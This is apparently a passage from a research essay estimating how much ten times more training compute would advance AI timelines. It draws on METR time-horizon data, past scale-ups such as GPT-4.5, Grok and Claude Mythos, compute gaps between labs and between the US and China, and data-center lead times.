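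| What rises tenfold | Time horizon multiplied by | Gain at a 7-month doubling time | Gain at a 4-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8 | 10.5 months | 6 months |
| Training and experiment compute, with researchers as a limit | 3.9 | 14 months | 8 months |
| Training and experiment compute, with no limit from researchers | 7.7 | 21 months | 12 months |

The finding that researchers make little difference therefore applies to a gradual slowdown but not to a sudden jump in compute, where the number of researchers determines whether the extra experiments add about 3 months or 10.

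*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 4 minutes. Ten times more training compute would have raised that to about 11 minutes with the same algorithms, and to about 31 minutes if algorithms had also benefited in full.

The algorithmic part of the gain arrives gradually, at a speed that depends on λ, which the paper does not estimate separately. Suppose experiment compute jumps tenfold and then keeps growing fourfold a year from the higher level. The second equation then implies that, if λ is 1, half of the extra algorithmic progress arrives in under 3 months and nine-tenths in 13 months. If λ is 0.5, half takes 8 months and nine-tenths takes more than two and a half years. A milestone that was two years away would come about 16 to 18 months sooner, instead of the full 21. The lab also needs several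 more months to train a new model before it sees any benefit.

The 21-month figure is close to what the compute trend alone implies. In this model, compute drives all progress, including progress in algorithms, so a lab with ten times more compute should be ahead by exactly the time compute normally takes to grow tenfold. At a growth rate of 4 times a year, that is 20 months. The paper also notes that OpenAI's compute and time horizon had been growing at nearly the same rate. On that basis, ten times more compute would give a tenfold longer time horizon, which is equivalent to 23 months of progress.

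Another check uses effective compute and leaves out time horizons. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, puts overall progress at about 15 times more effective compute a year. Ten times more training compute with the same algorithms is ten times more effective compute, so it is worth:

log 10 / log 15 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months

This is close to the 10.5 months calculated from the elasticity, but the two estimates are not independent. The elasticity determines how many doublings come from both a tenfold increase in compute and a normal year, so it cancels out when the gain is expressed in months. The gain then depends only on the growth rate of effective compute. The parameters in the 10.5-month calculation imply growth of about 14 times a year, nearly the same as Greenblatt's figure. At the 10.7 times a year that John Crox found for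 2020 to 2025, the gain would be just under 12 months.

The same cancellation makes the result less sensitive to errors in METR's measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that shift applied equally to every model, the gain from extra compute would not change. The date on which AI reaches a particular horizon would move by about 8 months at a 7-month doubling time, nearly as much as tenfold training compute would move it.

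Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a passage quoted by Epoch AI that companies frequently find algorithmic improvements equivalent to multiplying compute by about 1.2, sometimes by about 2, and occasionally by about 10. A tenfold increase in training compute is therefore equivalent to one of the occasional tenfold improvements, or to between three and four of the twofold ones.

### Why the forum estimate is higher

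A forum post titled *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* used a simpler method and got a larger figure. It combined METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and fitted a line through models from different developers and years. The slope was 0.694, so ten times more compute went with a time horizon about 5 times longer. Compute explained 73% of the variation.

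The comparison mixes the effects of compute and algorithms, as the author acknowledged. Models with more training compute also tend to be newer, so part of the gain that the line shows for compute comes from better methods. The author's example is Qwen2 72B, which used roughly as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer time horizon. Release date predicted the time horizon better than compute did.

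The elasticity from the Llama and Qwen families allows a rough correction. If compute alone has a slope of 0.454, the remaining 0.24 has to come from something else. It would take algorithms about 3.4 times better for every tenfold increase in compute to produce that difference:

0.454 × (1 + log 3.4) = 0.694

A factor of 3.4 is a plausible amount of algorithmic progress. On the trend, compute takes 17 to 20 months to grow tenfold, and algorithms that improve threefold each year would improve by a factor of 5 to 6 in that time. It is unsurprising that 3.4 is lower, because the sample also includes older and newer models with similar amounts of compute.

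A second regression in the same post used only GPT models and gave a factor of 3.2, much closer to 2.8. But it had only four data points, and the GPT models' algorithms also improved between generations, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

The mixture matters most when someone extends the line, because the line gives the compute required only if algorithms improve alongside compute as they did in the past. The author estimated that AI able to complete a task of 100 working years would need around 10^35 FLOP, against an optimistic limit of 10^31 FLOP from running 500,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for a year. He concluded that superintelligence was a long way off without a breakthrough in hardware or software. But if a lab stops at 10^31 FLOP and its algorithms continue to improve, the time horizon keeps rising.

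### A lasting lead and an early purchase

All the gains described so far assume that the lab's compute stays at ten times what it would otherwise have been. Few real investments would sustain that increase. A lab that signs a very large contract may receive in one year the chips it would have bought over the next two, and then buy little until the trend catches up.

Take a lab that gets ten times more training compute today and then adds nothing for 21 months, by which time it would have had that much anyway. Algorithms improve at their usual pace throughout. The table compares this with a lasting tenfold lead, using the 7-month doubling time and leaving out any extra algorithmic progress:

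| Time to the milestone on the old trend | With a lasting tenfold lead | With the same chips bought early |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| 15 months | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| 18 months | 7.5 months | 15 months |
| 24 months | 13.5 months | 24 months |

The gain is 10.5 months in every row with the lasting lead, but shrinks from 9 months to nothing with the early purchase. Running more experiments in the meantime would leave the lab with somewhat better algorithms, but in this model that advantage also fades, because the easy improvements are gone and the lab no longer has extra compute to look for harder ones.

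The value of an early purchase therefore depends on how close the milestone is. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder was about 15 months away and Lifland's was more than 40. On these figures, buying ten times more compute early would have brought Kokotajlo's date about 6 months closer and left Lifland's unchanged.

A lab that grows its compute tenfold in twelve months and then returns to the normal growth rate keeps a lead of only 2 to 2.5 times over the trend. That lead would bring human-level AI 3 to 4 months sooner with algorithms fixed, and 6 to 8 months sooner in the long run if experiments also expand and the supply of researchers doesn't limit them. These estimates are more realistic than the 10.5 or 21 months for a full tenfold lead over the trend.

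### What happens if compute slows down

Whitfill and colleagues applied their result to OpenAI's spending plans. They estimated its past R&D compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, converting dollars into FLOP with some guesswork about the chips, their prices and how fully the company used them. For future compute, they used the company's projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. On those projections, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that the slower rate continues after 2030 and that the amount of compute a dollar buys keeps growing as before.

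AI would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2029 if compute stayed on its old trend, and in 2033 with the slowdown. One-month tasks at 80% reliability would come 7 years later than in a simple extrapolation of the trend, and one-week tasks at 50% about 2 years later.

A slowdown in compute growth causes longer delays for milestones that require longer tasks and higher reliability, because less of the progress they need happens before the slowdown. Suppose compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year and the doubling time of the time horizon rises from 7 months to 14. A milestone that is one doubling away when the slowdown begins then arrives 7 months late, and one that is five doublings away arrives 35 months late.

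A one-time increase in compute can't make up for a long slowdown. Even the 21 months from the most favorable tenfold case cover only three doublings at the slower rate. However, a slowdown increases the time advantage of a tenfold lead. If compute doubles each year, it takes 40 months to grow tenfold instead of 20, so a lab that keeps a tenfold lead is twice as far ahead in time.

The forecast delay is longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. The authors also fitted a curve in which the elasticity falls as compute rises, and it matched the data slightly better, with a partial R² of 0.972. Under this curve, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grew from 2 years to 7, because diminishing returns mean the milestone requires more compute, and more of the growth needed to reach it falls in the slow period. The authors therefore regard their main forecasts as a lower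 bound on the delay if returns diminish.

Diminishing returns have less effect on how much time a tenfold compute lead saves. They shrink the gain in time horizon from both the extra compute and a normal year of progress, so a tenfold increase still saves about 10 months as long as effective compute stays on its trend.

### Has the link held since 2025?

When the paper came out, there was already reason to doubt that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, pointed out that horizons had grown about 3.3 times a year before 2024 and about 10 times a year since, with a recent doubling time of around 3.5 months. The post cited the paper's estimate that compute had grown 3 to 4 times a year, and found no matching acceleration in compute. After two years at the faster rate, horizons are about ten times longer than they would have been under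 the old trend, which would have taken another two years to reach the same level.

The paper's figures lead to the same conclusion. With a 4-month doubling time, the horizon grows eightfold a year. If compute and the algorithms that follow from it were the only cause, compute would have to grow about tenfold a year. It actually grows 4 to 5 times a year, which accounts for 60% to 70% of the doublings. Either the model leaves out something that explains the rest, or the elasticity is higher than 0.454.

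The time a lab gains from extra compute depends on which of these two explanations is right. If labs have found methods that improve models regardless of how much compute they have, progress is faster for everyone and a tenfold lead saves only the 6 to 12 months in the last column of the first table. If the new methods make compute more productive, a tenfold increase brings more doublings than before and the gain stays closer to 10 to 20 months. Reinforcement learning could fit either explanation. Labs expanded it quickly from a small base, so for a while it could grow much faster than total training compute.

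The forum post predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because that growth would end once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute. The first evidence from 2026 pointed against a slowdown. In January, Ajeya Cotra, by then at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, already slightly above the old trend. In March, her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours and called her software engineering forecasts much too conservative. The 95% interval for that measurement was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks left that were hard enough for the model.

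Progress had not slowed by the autumn either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Whitfill and colleagues' model excludes this kind of feedback, so its parameters describe the period up to 2025 better than they describe a lab where AI already does much of the research.

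Time horizons have also become harder to measure. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Without reliable horizons for the newest models, nobody can repeat the comparison of compute and time horizon for 2026 with much precision.

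### From a longer time horizon to human-level AI

A time horizon covers a narrower range of work than AGI does. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from people with about as little background on the task as a new hire. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for an essential kind of work is a tenth as long as the one for software and also doubles every 7 months, it reaches any given length about 23 months later.

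The gap may be larger for ordinary work inside the labs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of AI time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI measured internally and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months even if the horizon doubled every 4 months. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, the date of human-level AI depends more on how fast AI improves at messy work than on whether one lab has ten times more compute than the others.

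Greenblatt compared AI progress with the range of ability among people in a profession. GPT-4 scored around one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams with known human results, although the gain ranged from 0.5 on the SAT to 1.9 on AP calculus. He estimated that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times more effective compute than GPT-3.5. From this and other comparisons, he guessed that a tenfold increase in effective compute raises ability by roughly 1.2 standard deviations and also makes models somewhat cheaper and faster, but he stressed that the error bars were huge.

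He put the distance between the median employee of an AI company and its few best researchers at about 3 standard deviations. By that estimate, AI needs about 300 times more effective compute to cross the gap, which would take about 25 months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A lab that starts with ten times more training compute and keeps that lead would cross it in about 15 months.

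## What happened when labs trained with far more compute?

If ten times more training compute is worth about 10 months of progress, past jumps in compute should have visibly improved models. These jumps are imperfect tests, because labs changed their methods at the same time and most keep the amount of compute they use secret. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for models from OpenAI and xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, which is now part of SpaceX.

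| Step | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4 (2023) | 3×10^23 to 2.1×10^25 | 70-fold |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (2025) | 2.1×10^25 to 6.4×10^25 | 3-fold |
| Grok 2 (2024) to Grok 3 (2025) | 3.0×10^25 to 4.6×10^26 | 15-fold |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 (2025) | 4.6×10^26 to 5×10^26 | 1.1-fold |

The Grok 4 figure comes largely from xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. When a developer reveals too little about its chips or data, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the model's benchmark scores. It tried this on models with known compute and was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Estimates based on benchmark scores can't be used to test whether more compute raises scores, because they already rely on that assumption.

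### GPT-4 and GPT-4.5

The jump to GPT-4 was the largest of these and had the clearest effect. In Greenblatt's comparison, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by about one standard deviation on human exams. Some of that gain came from better methods, but OpenAI has not published how much.

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the usual example of a scale-up that disappointed. Its size is uncertain. The table implies three times GPT-4's compute, but Epoch AI's cost estimate for GPT-4.5 implies more. Its low end is 40,000 H100 chips running for 90 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so if training used 35% of that, the total is:

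40,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 0.35 × 10^15 = 1.1×10^26 FLOP

The high end is 5×10^26, so the range is 5 to 24 times GPT-4's compute, with a middle of around tenfold.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 scored 71% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 54% for its general-purpose model GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small model trained to reason, scored 80%.

Before reasoning training, labs typically spent about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on all later stages. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), reasoning training lets a lab cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and keep the same performance. For example, if a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further, a lab using reasoning methods could match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of further training. More pretraining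 still improved GPT-4.5, but OpenAI could get about as much improvement from reasoning training at a tenth of the price.

OpenAI could have done both, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because reinforcement learning on such a large model takes many trial runs and a large supply of good training problems, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI applied the new methods to a smaller model instead and released GPT-5 that August. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, expected the pause to be temporary. He wrote in a post quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that pretraining "isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

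### Ten times more reinforcement learning

OpenAI says it used about ten times as much training compute for o3, released in April 2025, as for o1, its first full reasoning model, released in December 2024. The factor of ten most likely refers to reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI reported that accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 74% to 92%. Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for either model, because their scores also depend on how much inference compute they use while reasoning.

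xAI made a larger jump in total compute. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP. It took first place in Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and lost it within weeks. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as Greenblatt estimates, a 15-fold increase is worth a full year of progress. xAI had started from behind, so most of that year went into catching up.

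Five months later came Grok 4. xAI said it had used ten times more compute on reinforcement learning than for Grok 3, as Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported. According to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025), xAI spent as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. If pretraining was the same for both models, as xAI's launch slides suggested, total training compute rose by a factor of only:

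(1 + 1) / (1 + 0.1) = 1.8

The increase in operations was probably smaller still, because chips work less efficiently when a model generates long answers than when it processes text in pretraining.

Grok 4 scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while the runner-up scored 26.9%. But xAI ran several copies of the model in parallel and compared their answers, so part of the gain came from inference compute. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, yet it did not seem much better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

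The tenfold increases that labs announced in 2025 were therefore mostly in reinforcement learning, which had been a small part of training. They added little to total training compute at first, but labs could not repeat them for long. Epoch AI cites one estimate that compute for reasoning training grows tenfold every four months. At that pace, reinforcement learning would soon use as much compute as pretraining, and another tenfold increase would multiply total training compute several times over.

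### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. It scored about 161 on Anthropic's own version of ECI, up from about 153 for Opus 4.6. The company's earlier models had gained around 15.5 points a year, a rate at which this increase would have taken about six months.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations: chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that make long tasks easier to learn, and AI assistance that sped up Anthropic's researchers. He found chance and compute the most plausible. AI assistance seemed too weak, since he estimated that it made overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

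The evidence for extra compute is indirect. Mythos costs about five times as much to use as Opus, which suggests a model about five times larger. Greenblatt guessed from Anthropic's supply of chips that training took around 10^27 FLOP, which is twice the estimate for Grok 4 and no more than the industry trend would predict for April 2026. But Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is 1.5×10^26 FLOP, so Anthropic's largest training run would have grown nearly sevenfold in under 11 months, compared with about fourfold on the industry trend.

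Five times more training compute with the same methods is worth:

log 5 / log 15 = 0.59 years, or 7 months

Compute could therefore account for the whole jump. But Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, though it kept the details secret. Both explanations can be right if the research made training at that size work. A year earlier, OpenAI had not yet managed to apply reasoning training to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

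Later models give mixed evidence. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the old trend. This suggests that size mattered, because a method that improved models of every size would probably have improved Opus 4.7 too, unless Anthropic had already done most of its training. But progress should have slowed again after a one-time increase in compute, and by autumn METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were instead advancing about twice as fast as before.

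The jump also looks smaller on Epoch AI's public index, where Todd reports that outside estimates put Mythos roughly on trend. These estimates are derived from Anthropic's own scores, not measured separately, but they allow a comparison with other companies' models. Anthropic had been behind on the public index and may simply have caught up. Anthropic's internal version of the index probably contains more coding tasks and more agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps by itself.

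### One step and several steps

After Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, some observers concluded that ten times more compute than GPT-4 had achieved too little to justify spending on another factor of ten. Many of the other leading models of the time had only three to five times GPT-4's compute, and a step of that size is hard to see. With the elasticity of 0.454 from the Llama and Qwen models, the time horizon grows by these factors:

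| Increase in training compute | Time horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.6 |
| 5-fold | 2.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.8 |
| 2,000-fold | 32 |

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon spanned a factor of 12, so measurement error can easily hide a 1.6-fold gain, as can differences in method between two labs. But these gains multiply with each increase in compute. Training with 2,000 times GPT-4's compute is technically possible by 2028 if labs can pay for it, and the formula gives a horizon 32 times longer for that increase, even without better algorithms.

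The large models of 2025 had other handicaps. Labs probably made several of them smaller than ideal for the available compute, partly because small models are cheaper to run. OpenAI also never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5. If reinforcement learning works better on a larger pretrained model, the benefit of the extra pretraining appears only after the lab has also done the reinforcement learning.

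This argument is a reason not to dismiss scaling too quickly, but it doesn't show that the gains continue. The 2,000-fold figure comes from extending a line fitted to models from 2024, and a curve with diminishing returns fitted the same data slightly better. Among the named models, only the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 increased compute by much more than tenfold, and nobody can fully separate the effect of that increase from the effect of almost three years of better methods.

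### Labs with unequal compute

Comparing labs at a single date removes the effect of methods improving over time, though labs still differ in staff and focus. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) expresses each lab's computing power as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic probably over 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned more computing power than any of them, but it is unclear how much of it was used by its AI lab, Google DeepMind.

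In both 2024 and 2025, Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing, yet by spring 2026 the two companies led in agentic coding. This is weaker evidence against the importance of compute than it may seem. When effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a lab with 40% as much compute is only about 4 months behind if its methods are equally good, and a modest advantage in methods can make up the difference. Anthropic has also been closing the gap, with its compute spending growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

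xAI looks like a harder case. SpaceX has the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, yet Musk said in November 2026 that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. However, having the largest site does not mean having the most compute. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, give figures that put Colossus 2 at the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. OpenAI and Anthropic spread their compute across many sites. If OpenAI's total grows fourfold in 2026, as Epoch AI projected in May, it will end the year at nearly 7 million.

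SpaceX also rents out much of its computing power. Anthropic has rented all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029, according to *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. If these are Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s, they equal about 275,000 H100s, or a quarter of Colossus 2's capacity.

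These leases have become a large business. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the full rate, Anthropic's rent alone would be about half of that. xAI has to split the remaining compute between serving Grok's users, running experiments and training new models. The split isn't public, so the size of Colossus 2 gives only a loose upper limit on how much compute xAI can use there for training.

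Some of SpaceX's compute was also poorly suited to training. The company had planned to link Colossus 1 with two newer sites and train its most advanced models on all three. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, describes delays in connecting the sites and mismatched chips. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same Bloomberg report, adds that the other sites are more than 10 miles away and that Colossus 1 mixes several generations of chips. Chips in a training run must stay synchronized, so the slowest ones delay the rest. Serving customers, or inference, is less demanding because separate groups of chips can answer separate requests. Anthropic uses Colossus 1 for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

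xAI was short of researchers too. 虎嗅网 reports that its pretraining team shrank from more than 20 people to fewer than five in the year to May 2026, that the leadership of its coding project changed at least four times, and that someone accidentally deleted important training data. In any model where progress depends on both labor and compute, a lab in this position gains little from extra chips.

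xAI's results therefore say little about whether compute matters. At the end of 2025 it had well under half of OpenAI's compute, which by the same calculation would leave it about 4 months behind even with equally good methods and staff. They do show that a large investment can fail to produce a lead when the chips don't work well together or the lab can't keep its researchers.

### China's small lag

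The gap in compute between American and Chinese labs is much wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Cottier and Bye estimate from satellite images of cooling equipment that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000), or 7% of Colossus 2. They think the data center is probably one of the largest in China.

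Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, so they have more compute than Huawei's output suggests. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of AI compute, though it said it didn't have a great sense of the current figure. Budgets also differ widely. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

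The best Chinese models nevertheless trail by only about four months on ECI, according to the AI Futures Project. The group suspected the true gap was larger, because a four-month lag in August would have meant that China already had a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which seemed false. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* puts the American lead at seven months, which is also small for such a large difference in compute.

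How long should the lag be? Suppose the best Chinese lab has 12% as much compute as the best American one, or 8.3 times less. If both have the same algorithms and effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the Chinese lab is behind by:

log 8.3 / log 15 = 0.78 years, or about 9 months

If each lab had to discover its own algorithms, the smaller lab would also fall behind in experiments, and its lag would nearly double to about 18 months under Whitfill and colleagues' parameters. A gap of four to seven months is far shorter, so Chinese labs are almost certainly not working out everything for themselves.

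Even shared algorithms don't fully explain a four-month gap. In four months, the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of 2.5, which leaves a factor of 3.4 unexplained. With a seven-month gap, the unexplained factor is 1.7. Chinese labs may make up the rest by copying the outputs of American models, by using more of their compute for training and less for customers, or by concentrating on the abilities that benchmarks measure. The lag may also be longer than ECI indicates.

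Copying outputs is known as distillation. A lab sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Mahmood said in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026 that Google, Anthropic and xAI had all accused Chinese companies of doing this, often through fraudulent accounts. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues that a repeated cycle of distillation and release would produce a steady lag of a few months. But the compute models also predict a steady lag for a lab whose share of the leader's compute stays constant, so the pattern alone can't show how much distillation contributes. Anthropic wants Washington to restrict both distillation and Chinese access to chips, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

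Followers also save compute by skipping failed experiments. Leading labs spend much of their research compute finding out which methods work. A lab that learns this from a published paper, an openly available model or a newly hired researcher avoids much of that computation. Denain and Wu's spending figures are consistent with this, since final training runs took a larger share at the two Chinese labs than at OpenAI. But the figures cover only three companies, and the difference could have other causes.

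If compute mattered much less than the models assume, some lab with little compute should have taken the lead by now. The America First Policy Institute's own comparison has the best Chinese models behind the best American ones throughout the period since early 2025, and Brookings describes Chinese labs, especially startups, as short of compute. The evidence fits better with the idea that following the leaders takes less compute than leading. Following also has limits. xAI spent months training its coding model on Claude's outputs, according to 虎嗅网, and still ended up behind Anthropic.

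## How quickly can one lab get ten times more compute?

A lab whose compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, gets ten times more in about 20 months. To get there faster, it can build or rent chips ahead of the trend, or move chips from customers and experiments to one training run. Reallocation can start immediately because the chips are already running. But the lab's total compute stays the same, so it can gain at most about 10 months, the gain from training compute alone, and running fewer experiments reduces that gain.

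### Moving chips into one training run

OpenAI is a good example because it has published its data center capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), and that about half of its compute that year went to R&D. Suppose final training runs took a tenth of the R&D half, roughly the share Epoch AI estimated for 2024. That is 87,000 H100s on average over the year. A tenfold increase takes 870,000, so another 783,000 have to come from other uses (figures in thousands):

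| Use | Normal split | Taken from experiments | Taken from customers | Taken from both in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 87 | 870 | 870 | 870 |
| Experiments and other research | 783 | 0 | 783 | 412 |
| Serving customers | 870 | 870 | 87 | 458 |

In the last column, experiments keep 53% of their chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. In this model, with the same staff, progress falls to 0.53^0.45, or 75% of its normal speed, so over six months the lab loses a month and a half of software progress.

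The yearly averages also don't show when the chips are used. If OpenAI did all its final training in four months of the year, it would use 261,000 chips during those months. A run with ten times the compute would need 2.6 million chips to finish in the same time, more than the company had. With 870,000 chips, the larger run would take a full year, and the extra eight months would cancel most of the 10-month gain.

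A lab that already puts more of its research compute into final runs has less to shift to them from experiments. By Denain and Wu's figures, MiniMax could have made its final runs only 4.4 times larger, even by stopping every experiment.

Reallocating existing compute can't increase total R&D compute tenfold at any of these companies. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so cutting off every customer would have increased its R&D compute by 66%. Taking compute from safety research would also free up little. Anthropic estimated that it used about 6% of its R&D compute for safety research in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

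A bigger jump would be possible if labs had first agreed to slow down. In a hypothetical example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), research on making AI more capable takes 66% of a lab's compute normally and 20% under a slowdown. A lab that abandoned such an agreement could more than triple the compute it uses for that research without buying more chips.

### The lead-time argument

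New capacity takes longer to arrive as the orders get larger. Edelman and Ho, in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, estimated how the lead time, from planning a project to using its results, depends on the size of the investment:

| Main constraint | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
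| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. One argument is that this matters because investors don't know what more compute will earn, so they don't pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They fund a smaller step, wait for the resulting product to make money, and then decide on the next. Longer lead times slow each of these rounds.

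Edelman and Ho started from OpenAI's compute in mid-2025, worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate a trillion-dollar cluster takes 5.3 years and arrives around 2030. They moved the date to about 2035. A delay of five years looks too long for less than two factors of ten, but the extra time accumulates. If the first 2.2-fold step takes a year, and each later step takes log 2.2 = 0.34 years longer than the one before, the total is:

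1 + 1.34 + 1.68 + 2.03 + 2.37 + (0.33 × 2.71) = 9.3 years

That gives late 2034, but the date is sensitive to the penalty. In their closing caveats, Edelman and Ho mention penalties of 8 or 4 months per factor of ten instead of a year, which would give 2033 or early 2032 by the same arithmetic.

The slowdown applies to a lab's total stock of compute. Training runs can grow faster than the stock for a while, because the lab can give them a larger share of it. Suppose the largest run uses 5% of a lab's yearly compute. If runs grow fivefold a year and the stock grows 2.2-fold, that share rises to 11% after one year, 26% after two and 59% after three, which leaves less than half for everything else. Edelman and Ho expected training compute to stay on its trend for another one to two years.

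They also listed ways their argument could fail. Investors might use better benchmarks to judge what a model is worth before it goes on sale, developers could apply for permits before the money arrives, and a government could pay for everything in advance. SpaceX's Colossus 1 was built in 122 days, while similar projects usually took one to two years.

### What labs had built and signed by late 2026

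The slowdown hasn't appeared so far. The 2.2-fold rate was based on the rise in OpenAI's spending from $6 billion to $13 billion in a year, but the company planned to roughly triple its spending in 2026. If its computing power keeps growing fourfold a year, the constraint on training runs nearly disappears, because the share of the stock used by a run that grows fivefold a year would increase only 1.25-fold annually.

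Construction also sped up. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Edelman and Ho had cited Meta's Hyperion site as a project with a lead time of four to five years, expected in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now projects that Hyperion will become the world's largest data center in January 2028, perhaps before it is complete.

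The projects under construction show some slowing after that burst. In Epoch AI's June 2026 projections, no site passes Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100 equivalents until October 2027. Hyperion then reaches 3.7 million, a 3.4-fold increase over 18 months. Doubling every seven months would have produced a 5.9-fold increase. Developers may still announce or speed up other sites, but they have little time left to open them in 2027.

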